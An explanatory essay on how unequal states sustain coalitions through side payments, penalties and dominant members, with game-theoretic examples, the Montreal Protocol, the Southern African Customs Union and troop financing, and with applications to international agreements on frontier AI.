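# Asymmetric international coalitions: side payments, gradual rule harmonisation and dominant members, and their use for frontier AI

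## What an asymmetric coalition is and why unequal states form one

An asymmetric coalition is a group of states with very unequal capacity or stakes that accept common rules or commitments. Examples include military alliances led by one great power and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which rich and poor countries phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Researchers now propose similar arrangements for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) because few states can build such models, but many more would be affected if something went wrong. The theory predates the AI debate and was developed mostly to study pollution and fisheries, which still provide its standard examples.

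States are unequal here if they differ in capacity or stake. Capacity is what a state can do or withhold, such as building chips, training models or closing a market. Stake is how much a state gains from each unit of restraint or effort by the whole group.

The United States and Colombia differed greatly in their capacity to cut carbon emissions. Parson and Zeckhauser (1995), in *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, put American emissions in the 1980s at about 1,300 million tons of carbon and Colombian emissions at about 120 million. A ten per cent American cut would have removed more carbon than Colombia could have removed by eliminating its emissions entirely.

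States can have unequal stakes in the same outcome. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) points out that the costs of conserving biological diversity fall mainly on countries with tropical rainforest, while the benefits go to the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. On that account, Germany has a larger stake than Brazil in conserving Brazil's rainforest, but depends on Brazil to conserve it.

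Capacity and stake are easy to confuse because they often go together. Parson and Zeckhauser's model builds in this link. A larger country produces more emissions and also cares more about total emissions, because it contains more of the people whom pollution harms. But stakes also vary with wealth, exposure, political values and the cost of acting. Parson and Zeckhauser collected estimates of the cost of protecting coasts against a one-metre rise in sea level, which ranged from 40 to 1,800 dollars per person depending on the region. A state with high capacity and a small stake is difficult for any coalition, because the others need its restraint but it has little reason of its own to hold back.

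### Free riding in numbers

Free riding means enjoying the results of others' restraint or effort without contributing. Two states, A and B, are enough to show it. Suppose that each state that restrains itself produces a benefit of 3 for A and a benefit of 3 for B, and that restraint costs the state that practises it 4. (The numbers are the economist Scott Barrett's.) The payoffs are then:

| | B restrains | B does not |
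|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 2, B 2 | A −1, B 3 |
| **A does not** | A 3, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 2 by doing the same and 3 by not doing so. If B does not restrain itself, A gets −1 by restraining itself and 0 by not doing so. Either way, A does better by 1 if it does not restrain itself, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with 0 when they could have had 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

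If the stakes are unequal, so that A gains 5 from each restraining state while B still gains 3, A will restrain itself even if it is alone, because its gain of 5 exceeds the cost of 4. B then gains 3 without restraining itself, and would gain only 2 if it joined in. The economist Olson (2008), in *collective action*, called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small", and cited military alliances and international organisations as examples. B's restraint is worth 5 to A and leaves B only 1 worse off, so any payment between 1 and 5, made on condition that B restrains itself, leaves both better off. The simplest reason for unequal states to form a coalition is that one gains more from the other's restraint than the other loses by providing it.

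### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

Inside a country, A and B would sign a contract that fined either of them 2 for failing to show restraint. Unrestrained behaviour would then yield 1 instead of 3, or −2 instead of 0, so restraint would be the better choice in both cases. Nobody can collect such a fine from a state. An injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but FAO notes that the Court cannot make the offender defend itself or bear the punishment. Barrett (1999) adds in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no state has to sign a treaty, and no police force compels a signatory to keep its promises.

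So the agreement must be self-enforcing, which means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. This condition is hard to meet. In an FAO example, ten identical countries share a polluted resource, and each earns 3,800 without an agreement. If two of them form an agreement, each member earns 4,000 and each outsider earns 4,600. A third country can join and still earn 4,600, so it loses nothing. A fourth would earn 5,600 as a member but already earns 6,200 outside, so the agreement stops at three members. The total for all ten countries rises from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

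In 1965, Olson conjectured that only small groups could sustain full cooperation. Each member of a group of ten identical members receives a tenth of the benefit its own effort produces for the group, while each member of a group of a million receives only a millionth. Olson thought large groups could overcome this only with what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a particular member has contributed.

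Game theory seemed to contradict him, because if the same states meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, the threat of retaliation can in principle sustain cooperation in a group of any size. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reconciled the two results by asking whether the injured states would carry out the threat, given that their diplomats can always renegotiate.

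If one state breaks the agreement, the others punish it by not restraining themselves for one period, while the offender makes amends by restraining itself alone. With the payoffs in the table, each punisher gets 3 in that period. If they instead forgave the offender at once and all states returned to restraint, each would get 3N − 4, where N is the number of states. With two states that is 2, so the injured state prefers to punish and the threat is credible. With three states it is 5, so the two injured states prefer to forgive. The offender can predict this, so the threat does not deter it.

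Full cooperation among N states survives only if N ≤ (b + c)/d, where c is the cost of restraint and each state that restrains itself provides a gain of b to a state that does not and d to a state that does. How small the group must be therefore depends on the payoffs. In Barrett's examples, the limit is two states under one set of payoffs, four under another and 150 under a third.

In the case with 150 members, restraint costs a state 149 and yields 1 per restraining state, so a universal agreement leaves each member only 1 better off. With the payoffs in the table, 150 restraining states would each gain 446, but a self-enforcing agreement on full restraint cannot hold even three of them. Barrett finds more generally that the larger the total gain from full cooperation, the fewer states can sustain it. He reads the near-universal Montreal Protocol as consistent with this. The benefit of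 banning ozone-depleting chemicals was so large relative to the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. The treaty therefore only had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, and threats of trade sanctions against non-members helped achieve this.

### Joining and complying

A coalition can fail because states stay out or because they sign and then cheat. Scholars of treaties argued for years about cheating. Some observed that states nearly always keep the treaties they sign, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Others replied that states keep them because they sign only treaties that require little of them. Barrett granted the first group's premise by assuming that every signatory complies perfectly, then asked how many states would sign. With five states and the payoffs in the table, only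 two sign. They get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each. An outsider that joined would get only 5, so the outsiders stay out. If either member left, the other would no longer gain from restraint and the agreement would collapse, so both members stay.

Perfect compliance therefore does nothing to cure free riding. But a threat strong enough to keep members from leaving is also strong enough to make them comply, because a member that cheats can harm the others no more than it would by leaving. Customary international law also makes compliance easier to secure than participation, since it obliges states to keep the treaties they have signed but does not oblige them to sign any. Barrett faulted the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change for concentrating on targets and timetables and neglecting the means to secure participation and enforcement.

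This argument assumes that all states can see what the others do, which may not hold outside environmental policy. Where states can cheat in secret, compliance becomes a separate problem again.

Barrett also assumes identical states, as he acknowledges. Parson and Zeckhauser compare two unequal countries, Alpha and Beta, with Alpha three times as populous. Without an agreement, Alpha cuts emissions more than Beta because it suffers more of the harm, and total emissions are lower than they would be if the same people lived in two countries of equal size. But the inequality makes it harder to negotiate further cuts. Because Alpha has already cut, the best joint outcome can require much larger further cuts from Beta, and may leave Beta worse off than with no agreement. Beta will then refuse unless somebody pays it.

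With more states, unequal ones may cooperate more than identical ones. Parson and Zeckhauser model ten countries sized like the largest carbon emitters of the 1980s. No country considers joining until every larger one has joined, and all members cut emissions by the same proportion. The United States and the Soviet Union gain by cutting together even if no other country joins. China would not gain by joining them alone. But if China and Germany join together, both do better than outside, and neither leaves because each expects that if it left, the other would too. The same reasoning supports a coalition of nine, while the tenth country prefers to stay out.

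Nine is well above the three in FAO's example, but inequality does not explain all of the difference. The two models also use different cost functions and make different assumptions about what happens when a member leaves. In FAO's model the remaining members stay together and cut less, whereas in Parson and Zeckhauser's they may leave too.

### When the problem is only to agree on a standard

The problems discussed so far are public-good problems, in which everyone gains from restraint but each would rather leave it to others. Much international cooperation is easier than this. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, a 1985 political science article, criticises scholars for treating the prisoners' dilemma as the whole problem of cooperation.

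 In a coordination problem everyone gains from following the same standard, and the best choice for each state depends on what the others choose.

Suppose two states, A and B, must choose between technical standards X and Y, and both get nothing if they choose differently. A's industry already uses X, so a shared X is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, while a shared Y is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. They may argue for years over which standard to share. Once they have settled on X, though, B will not leave, because it would then get nothing, so nobody needs to enforce the arrangement. Barrett (2016), in slides on climate negotiations, judged the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination".

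If a treaty's members refuse to trade with outsiders, each state prefers to join once enough others have. Joining then becomes a coordination problem, even though the restraint the treaty requires is still a prisoners' dilemma.

Unequal states have three main tools for addressing these problems. A side payment is money, technology, market access or protection given to a state in return for joining or complying. Staged harmonisation brings national rules into line with a common standard in steps, so that states that start far from it have time to adjust. A dominant member has resources or a market large enough to shape the terms for the rest. According to hegemonic stability theory, cooperation depends on having such a member.

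In a coordination problem, harmonisation is most of the solution, and a payment at most compensates the state that gives up its preferred standard. In a public-good problem, states that adopt identical rules on paper are just as tempted to free ride as before, but a payment can make restraint worth their while. Someone has to keep paying, however, and Barrett argues that side payments under the Montreal Protocol moved the difficulty from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts in poor ones.

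### What states might promise each other on frontier AI

A joint commitment on frontier AI could contain both kinds of problem. Its clearest public-good element is a limit on compute, the processing power (chiefly advanced chips in data centres) used to train and run AI models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines an agreement that caps the compute used to train a model and raises the cap in steps as conditions are met. Such a cap would slow development but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would still improve models. Finke supposes that China and the members of NATO sign, that some weaker states stay out, and that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so the main reason to comply is to avoid damage to a state's reputation.

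The incentive to free ride on such a cap is the same as the one in the table. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes countries that benefit when others restrict dangerous AI capabilities but would rather keep their own advantage.

Under a milder commitment, states would report large training runs to one another, test models before release by agreed methods, and give notice of serious incidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists shared evaluation practices, technical standards, incident reporting and information exchange among the useful joint measures, and does not treat identical regulation everywhere as necessary. Agreeing on a test method or a reporting form is largely a coordination problem. Using it candidly is harder, because a report can reveal the capabilities of a state or its companies to rivals. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) identifies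 competitive pressure as a reason for both states and companies to conceal those capabilities. It proposes starting with a few willing states or laboratories and letting overlapping coalitions grow as trust grows.

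## When side payments can hold a coalition together

Two states can agree on a side payment whenever one gains more from the other's restraint than the other loses by it. With more states, the payment must be larger, because a state that leaves the coalition still benefits from whatever the remaining members do. It therefore wants compensation both for its effort and for giving up the chance to free-ride. Whether the other members can afford this depends mainly on how unequal the states' stakes are.

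### The two-stage game

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, worked this out for a two-stage game. First, all states decide simultaneously whether to join a single agreement open to anyone. Then the members choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Members may then pay one another, but no money comes in from outside, so the payments add up to zero.

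Effort in this model means cutting emissions. In the simplest version, a state with stake m gains m from every unit of effort, no matter who provides it, and q units of its own effort cost it q²/2. A state outside the coalition adds effort until the next unit would cost more than m, so it provides m units. Coalition members also count what each unit is worth to the other members. If M is the sum of the members' stakes, each member provides M units.

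When a member leaves, its own effort drops from M to m. The remaining members cut back by m units each, because they no longer take the leaver's interests into account. So the leaver saves on effort but loses some of the benefit.

Without payments, a self-enforcing agreement is internally stable (no member gains by leaving while the others stay) and externally stable (no outsider gains by joining). With payments, every member must be better off inside than outside after the transfers, and it must be impossible to add another state through payments that still meet this condition for every member.

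Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge prove a lemma that shows whether side payments can hold an agreement together without checking every way to divide the money. A member's gain from staying is what it gets inside the agreement before payments, minus what it would get by leaving. Payments can hold the agreement together exactly when the members' gains add up to a positive total. If the total is positive, the members that gain can cover the losses of the rest and have something left over. Conversely, if every member prefers to stay after payments, the total must be positive without them too, because payments between members cancel out in the sum. The agreement stops growing when the total is zero or negative for every group with one more member.

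They call such an agreement only "potentially" self-enforcing, because the members could still fall out over who gets the surplus.

In the simplest version, a member with stake m gains mM + (n − 3/2)m² − M²/2 by staying, where n is the number of members. Summing over all members and rearranging gives a test. The total gain is at least zero when

sum of (m/M)² over all members ≥ (n − 2)/(2n − 3)

The left side measures how concentrated the stakes are. It is 1/n if all members have equal stakes and close to 1 if one member has nearly all the stakes. Three identical states meet the test exactly, with 1/3 on both sides. Four identical states fail, because they have 1/4 on the left and need 2/5. Payments cannot help them, because all four have the same reason to leave and none has a reason to pay.

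### A large state and three small ones

Suppose that four states have stakes of 6, 1, 1 and 1. Their payoffs are as follows (this is arithmetic from the model, not a result that Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge published):

| | Large state (stake 6) | Each small state (stake 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 36 | 8.5 |
| All four inside, before payments | 175.5 | −4.5 |
| This state leaves, the other three stay | 72 | 24.5 |
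| Gain from staying | 103.5 | −29 |

The stakes add up to 9, so each member provides 9 units of effort and the group provides 36. If one small state left, the other three members would provide 8 units each and the leaver 1, for a total of 25. The leaver would lose 11 units of benefit but save 40 in effort costs, a net gain of 29. The three small states therefore need 87 between them to stay. If the large state left, it would lose 21 units worth 6 each to it, or 126, and save only 22.5 in effort costs. It can therefore pay the 87 and still be 16.5 better off than if it left. The coalition also passes the test, since the left side is 39/81, or about 0.48, and four members need 0.40.

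Without payments, no agreement among these states is stable. A small state would leave any agreement that contains the large one, and the large one would want to join any agreement among the small ones. Total effort would stay at 9 units, compared with 36 with payments.

A small state gets −4.5 inside the agreement and would get 8.5 if there were no agreement at all, so a payment of 13 would make up its loss. The other 16 of the 29, more than half, is needed only because a small state could leave and free-ride on an agreement that the others keep. If the members could convince each small state that its exit would end the whole agreement, the large state could pay 39 in total instead of 87.

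Sælen's *Side-payments* describes a scheme by Chander and Tulkens (1995) that keeps every country in the coalition, assuming that a single withdrawal would dissolve it. Barrett and other critics doubt that this threat is credible. It would not be credible in the example, because the three remaining states would still gain from carrying on.

The large state could not afford to add a fifth state with a stake of 1. Each of the four small states would then need 36.5 to stay, or 146 in total, and the large state would gain only 136. If the large state's stake were 7 instead of 6, the small states would need 184 in total and the large state would gain 188, so it could just afford to pay them.

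The lemma does not specify how to divide the surplus. *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) describes the usual solution, in which every member receives what it would get by leaving plus a share of the surplus. With equal shares, the large state in the four-member agreement would pay each small state about 33. Other shares would stabilise the same coalition, so a dispute over them is purely about distribution, though it can still cause the agreement to fail.

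### How concentrated the stakes must be

The condition gets stricter as the agreement grows. The table shows the stakes, calculated from the model, that the payers need if every other member has a stake of 1.

| Members | One payer: stake needed | Its share of the total stake | Two equal payers: stake needed by each | Their joint share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 59% | 7.9 | 89% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 63% | 18.2 | 92% |
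| 10 | 18.9 | 68% | 129.5 | 97% |

These conditions are hard to meet. To hold nine small states, a single payer must itself receive about 68 per cent of the ten members' combined gain from a unit of effort. Even very unequal stakes can fall well short. If four states hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the total, the squares of their shares sum to 0.30, but a four-member coalition needs 0.40.

However, the right side of the test approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, so a state with more than about 71 per cent of the total stake passes on its own, however many members there are. Two equal payers contribute at most 1/2 together, so they must hold almost the entire stake. Three equal payers contribute at most 1/3, which is too little for any agreement with a fourth member. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge reach the same conclusion for two types of state: only one or two states with a large stake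 can buy the cooperation of the rest.

Their working paper gives lower thresholds for a single payer, 3.73 for four members and 15.94 for ten, but these come from an error in solving the paper's own condition. At a stake of 4, where its table shows an agreement of four, the three small states would need 45 and the large one would gain only 43.5. The error does not change the direction of the result, which is that a payer can keep more members in the coalition when stakes are more unequal.

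### Why the payer must have the largest stake

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge find that side payments hardly help when states have equal stakes and differ only in the cost of effort. States with high costs could pay those with low costs to do more, but such payments can hold together a coalition of no more than two states.

Side payments fail, for example, in a coalition of four states with a stake of 1 each, where one state can provide effort at a tenth of the usual cost. The best plan for the group gives that state 40 units of effort and the others 4 each. That state would be 42 better off if it left, but the other three gain only 7.5 each from staying, so they can offer it at most 22.5 in total. Lowering its cost further widens the gap, because the plan then gives it even more to do.

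The relevant inequality is therefore in stakes. The payer has to be the state that gains most from the agreement, which need not be the richest. If one of the small states in the first example were the wealthiest country, it would still be 29 better off outside and would have no reason to pay anyone.

The model assumes that a state with a large stake has the money to pay. Poorer countries tend to be more vulnerable to climate change, so in some climate models, Sælen notes, they end up compensating rich ones. He considers this politically unrealistic and includes an option in his own simulations that rules out payments from a poorer to a richer country.

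In an agreement on frontier AI, the state that most wants the others to hold back would be the natural payer. That could be the state with the most compute, but only if its government believes the country has a lot to lose from what others build.

Finus and McGinty extend the model to any mixture of stakes and costs. They find that, with side payments, even a coalition of all states can be stable under many unequal distributions, sometimes with very large gains. Inequality can also help without payments if the states with the largest stakes have the lowest costs. The best plan then requires little effort from the states with small stakes, so they have little reason to leave.

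### Barrett's model of strong asymmetry

Barrett's *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. As Sælen summarises it, the model has only rich and poor states, each of which either pollutes or abates, and abatement has larger costs and benefits for the rich. Side payments have almost no effect when the states are alike, but when they are strongly unequal, a stable coalition can contain all the poor states and a substantial share of the rich ones.

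Barrett argues that side payments can work under strong asymmetry because everybody knows the poor states would never join an agreement without them. This in effect commits the poor states to staying out unless somebody pays, so a rich state has no reason to wait and hope that they will join for nothing. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge add that strong asymmetry also makes the payments affordable, since a state with a very large stake gains enough to cover what the others would get by free riding.

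Fujita (2006), in *A comment on 'International Cooperation for Sale'*, found that the solution to Barrett's 2001 model requires a condition that usually does not hold. According to Sælen, Fujita showed that the equilibrium exists only within a very narrow range of parameters and that Barrett's own numerical example is not an equilibrium. Barrett's model is therefore weak support for the idea that unequal states can buy cooperation, but the idea also follows from the model in which states choose how much effort to make.

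The later model also needed correction. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge had claimed that, without payments, one state with a larger stake and one with a smaller stake could form a stable pair if the stakes differed by no more than about 40 per cent. Glanemann (2012), in *Can international environmental cooperation be bought*, proved that they cannot. The pair is not externally stable, because another state with the larger stake would always gain by joining. Her comment does not challenge the model's results on agreements with payments.

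### When the prospect of payment keeps states out

Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement*, concluded that side payments can lead to higher total emissions than if payments had been impossible. When countries that have committed themselves to cooperate pay the others to cut emissions, both sides can gain. But a country that expects such an offer has less reason to commit itself in the first place, so fewer countries may join.

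The state with a stake of 6 and its three small partners illustrate the mechanism, although Hoel and Schneider's model is different. Suppose that one small state has left. If it then raised its effort from 1 unit to 8, the three remaining members would gain 56 and the small state would lose 24.5, so a deal between them would create a surplus of 31.5. If the small state expects to get half of that surplus after leaving, it will want a payment of 44.75 to stay in the agreement, instead of 29. The three small states would then need about 134 in total, more than the 103.5 that the large state gains.

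Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge reply that Hoel and Schneider's result depends critically on the assumption that all countries are identical except for a non-environmental cost, which represents social norms and varies with the number of signatories. This is a fair point, but the two models also differ in who receives payments. Hoel and Schneider let members pay outsiders, while in the two-stage game only members receive money.

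A coalition might therefore try to avoid the problem by announcing that it will never pay outsiders. States may not believe this, because the coalition would still benefit from making a deal with a state that had stayed out.

*Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* reaches nearly the opposite result with different rules. In its model, voluntary payments from members to non-members enlarge a club from at most three countries to half of all countries. If non-members can also make payments, an equilibrium with full participation exists. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether paying outsiders helps, because the answer depends on who may pay whom and in what order.

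### Large coalitions that achieve little

The number of members is a poor measure of a coalition's success. According to Finus and McGinty, Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013) showed that the right degree of inequality can make larger coalitions stable even without side payments. But these coalitions achieve little, because the extra members are states whose participation hardly matters.

In the same model, a coalition of three states can add much more effort than a coalition of four. In one example, one state has a stake of 14 and three have a stake of 1 each, and effort costs those three 128 times as much. All four will stay in an agreement without payments, though only just, and total effort rises from 14.0 to 17.4 units. In a second example, there are only three states, each with the same stake and costs as the large state in the first. They can also form an agreement without payments, and total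 effort rises from 42 to 126 units, a gain of 84 compared with less than 4 for the larger coalition.

Payments can do better, as in the first example, where they raised total effort fourfold. But that result assumes that every unit of effort is worth the same however much the others do, so outsiders do not respond when members work harder. *International Environmental Agreements* (2018) instead assumes that environmental damage rises faster as pollution accumulates. Payments still enlarge the coalition, and more so when the states are more unequal. However, the new members all come from the states that suffer less from pollution, and total emissions fall very little.

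If some states slow their development of frontier AI, an outsider may speed up its own to catch up or pull ahead. The linear model leaves out this reaction, so it probably makes side payments look more effective than they would be.

Simulations with data on real countries give mixed results. Sælen modelled a climate club that one or two enthusiastic countries start and then enlarge by paying others to join. If the worldwide benefits of cutting emissions are at least about three times the costs, one or two large emitters can start a club that grows to cover a substantial share of global emissions. The payments total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Sælen attributes this result to the large asymmetries between countries and presents the model as a thought experiment rather than a forecast.

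Other simulations that Sælen reviews are more discouraging. Weikard and colleagues (2006) tried eight rules for sharing the gains and found only small stable coalitions under each. Nagashima and colleagues (2009) found that payments based on current emissions could do worse than no payments at all. Even with the best possible payments, an ambitious coalition of the United States, China and the fifteen pre-2004 members of the European Union was not stable. Dong (2012) surveyed the theory in *Cooperation among Asymmetric Countries* and concluded that payments hardly help identical countries and often help unequal ones, but that no general result is available.

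### Compliance, rival agreements and hidden stakes

The two-stage game assumes that members keep their promises. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the term "self-enforcing" is therefore misleading, since it refers only to stable membership and not to enforcement of the agreement once it is in place.

Payments add new ways to cheat. A recipient can take the money without making the effort, and a payer can withhold the money after the recipient has made the effort. If there are several payers, each would prefer that the others pay. Sælen cites an argument by Finus that payments make recipients easier to discipline and payers harder to discipline. A recipient that cheats loses its future payments, whereas a payer that cheats avoids both its own effort and the money it owes, so the others need a stronger threat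 to deter it. The payer that the coalition depends on most is therefore also the hardest member to hold to its commitments.

Side payments may be possible even when enforcement is limited. *Enforcement and cost-effectiveness of international environmental agreements* analyses payments among unequal countries that carry out an agreement in steps, and its simulations still show gains from cooperation.

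The game also allows only one agreement. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge defend this assumption for global environmental problems, where the United Nations usually launches a single treaty. It is harder to defend for AI, because the United States and China could each lead a coalition. A small state could then leave one coalition either to free ride or to join the other. If the other coalition also offers money or technology, keeping that state requires a larger side payment.

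Efforts in the model add up, so one state can make up for another. But in some problems, such as preventing money laundering, the weakest effort determines the result for everyone. Caparrós and Finus (2016) find that identical states need no agreement in these cases, because none gains by doing more than the others. Unequal states do need one, but they fail to reach it without payments. Well-designed payments can make even a coalition of all states stable. Protecting AI models from theft may be a similar case, if thieves can choose the least protected copy.

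Finally, everyone in the game knows everyone else's stake, but real governments can hide theirs. A small state that pretends to care less about the agreement can ask for more money, and a large state that does the same can offer less. In the agreement with stakes of 6, 1, 1 and 1, the surplus is 16.5. If each small state asked for 6 more than the 29 it needs, their demands would add up to 105. The large state gains only 103.5, so it would refuse, even though the agreement could have left all four better off.

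Governments are uncertain about their own stakes in AI, because those stakes depend on how dangerous future systems turn out to be. A government that changed its mind about the danger would also change its estimate of its stake, and therefore the side payment it would make or accept. If the large state lowered its estimate from 6 to 4, it could no longer afford to pay its three partners.

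## How payments and penalties have been used

A coalition can keep a reluctant member by paying it to stay or by penalising it for leaving. In the example of one large state and three small ones, a payment of 29 would keep each small state in, and so would a trade penalty of 29 on any state that leaves. Using the penalty saves the large state 87 but leaves each small state with −4.5, compared with 8.5 without any agreement.

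A coalition can also combine payments and penalties. With a penalty of 16 on any state that leaves, a payment of 13 to each small state is enough, and no small state is worse off than it would be without an agreement. The Montreal Protocol works in much the same way.

### The Montreal Protocol

Rich countries made and used most of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that the 1987 Montreal Protocol controls. China and India, which expected to need many more refrigerators, did not sign at first, and India in particular wanted money and technology before it would. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

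Developing countries that used little of the main chemicals per person also got a grace period, originally ten years. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, while developing countries had until 2010. By then substitutes were cheaper and better tested.

Rich countries pay into the fund roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues. The fund covers what the treaty calls "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs of complying beyond what a country or firm would have spent anyway. For example, if a refrigerator factory needs $5 million of new equipment but would have spent $2 million on routine replacement, its incremental cost is $3 million. If the new process also saves $500,000 in running costs, the incremental cost falls to $2.5 million.

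This rule keeps payments low because it compensates countries for their effort but not for giving up the chance to free-ride. In the four-state example, it corresponds to the payment of 13 rather than 29. Recipients still have a reason to exaggerate their costs, so a committee of seven members from rich countries and seven from developing countries approves the spending.

The trade ban deals with free riding. Members may not buy the controlled chemicals from non-members or sell to them. A country without a chemical industry would therefore have struggled to get CFCs once the main producers had joined, and a producer outside the treaty would have lost most of its export markets. A non-member can escape the ban by showing that it meets the treaty's limits, so the penalty targets states that keep polluting rather than all non-members.

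The parties renegotiate the payments every three years. They start from a report by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the treaty's expert body, according to the Multilateral Fund. For 2027–2029, TEAP estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The parties agreed on $695 million at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026. Of this, $360 million is new money and $335 million is carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

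The total is between 41 and 57 per cent of what TEAP thought necessary, and 28 per cent below the record 965 million for 2024–2026 reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates said the new sum did not match developing countries' needs, but the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. Since the fund still had 335 million unspent, a lack of cash was probably not the only thing delaying projects. But the new contributions cover less than a third of TEAP's lower estimate, and TEAP expects needs to stay above a billion dollars in 2030–2032.

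A developing country that cannot meet its obligations because it has not received promised money or technology can notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do. Nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met. Rich countries therefore cannot easily cut the money and still insist on the original timetable.

The Ozone Secretariat says that the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Only part of this is due to the fund, because rich countries were responsible for most of the original use and, according to Barrett, would have wanted a ban even without the others. The fund brought in countries that had less to gain and whose consumption was about to grow.

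Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are a harder test because each country gains less from acting, relative to the cost. Industry adopted HFCs as substitutes because they do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries agreed to phase them down, and KT Press gives the target as an 80 per cent cut in consumption by 2047. The ban on trade in HFCs with non-members starts only in 2033, so for now the amendment relies mainly on payments. allAfrica reports that the fund has approved at least 91 national plans for the first stage.

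Compliance is also harder to check. Measurements show more HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing, in the atmosphere than national reports can account for. In Kigali the parties encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis, but could not agree on new measures against illegal trade. A trade ban on non-members does not address the unexplained emissions, because they may come from members that nobody has identified.

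### The Southern African Customs Union

The Multilateral Fund pays for specific changes, and its work should eventually end. South Africa, by contrast, has paid its neighbours for more than a century. It belongs to the Southern African Customs Union, which dates from 1910, along with Botswana, Lesotho, Namibia and Eswatini. Goods move between the five without customs duties, and all five charge the same duties on goods from elsewhere.

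South Africa produces about nine-tenths of the union's output and collects most of its duties. The duties go into a common pool with excise taxes on products such as fuel, alcohol and tobacco. In 1910 the smaller territories, then under British administration, received fixed shares totalling about 1.3 per cent of the pool. A 1969 agreement tied their shares to their imports and consumption, then raised the result by 42 per cent. The increase compensated them for higher prices, for industry's tendency to locate in South Africa and for their loss of control over tariffs, which South Africa set alone.

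The members agreed on the present formula in 2002. It has three components:

| Component | How the members divide it |
|---|---|
| Customs duties | By each member's share of the goods that members import from one another |
| 85% of excise taxes | By each member's share of the union's output |
| The other 15% of excise taxes (development component) | In roughly equal parts, with slightly more for poorer members |

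The customs component strongly favours the smaller members, because they buy far more from South Africa than it buys from them. Suppose that the pool holds 60 in customs duties and 60 in excise taxes, and that South Africa has 90 per cent of the output but only 20 per cent of the imports from other members. It then receives 12 from customs duties, about 46 from the main excise component and about 2 from the development component. The total is 60, or half the pool. The other four countries share the other half, although they produce only a tenth of the output. (The figures are invented, but the division is close to the real one.)

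In return, South Africa gets a secure market and a large say over tariffs. The 2002 agreement called for a joint tariff board to take over the technical work from South Africa's trade commission, but the board was still not operating two decades later. The tariffs protect South African manufacturers, so consumers in the smaller countries pay more for some goods. Part of the money therefore compensates those countries for higher prices. The size of that part depends on how much the tariffs raise prices, which is hard to measure.

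The smaller governments depend heavily on the pool. It typically supplies around 40 per cent or more of government revenue in Lesotho and Eswatini, about a third in Namibia and somewhat less in Botswana. These shares can change sharply, because customs duties fall when imports fall and the union later corrects payments based on wrong forecasts. After the financial crisis of 2008, payments dropped steeply, and by 2011 Eswatini (then Swaziland) was struggling to pay its public employees.

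The smaller members' dependence makes the union stable, but it also leaves them vulnerable to the South African government's decisions. A government that left would have to replace a large part of its budget, and its traders would face duties in their main market. Lesotho is also entirely surrounded by South Africa. So although the union pays its smaller members generously, their poor alternatives also discourage them from leaving, much as a penalty would elsewhere.

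South Africa has complained about the cost and proposed using part of the money for regional development projects, but the members have not agreed on a new formula. With a fixed formula, they at least don't have to renegotiate every year. The Zollverein, the nineteenth-century German customs union, also used a fixed formula, but divided its revenue by population.

### Paying for troops

Military coalitions outside the United Nations have no standing formula for paying contributors, so each partner can bargain separately. *Buying Allies* (Henke 2019) uses American archives and interviews with officials to study such bargains in seven operations since the Second World War. Henke chose operations led by the United States, NATO, the United Nations and the African Union to show that the practice was not limited to one kind of coalition. The United States paid for troops or organised the payments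 in all seven, but she also gives shorter examples of payments by France, Britain, Australia and others.

The states that pay are those that care most about the operation, which Henke calls pivotal states. This fits the model in which the state with the largest stake has to pay. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States persuaded Germany, Japan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia to finance much of the cost, and collected more than 16 billion dollars to distribute to other coalition members.

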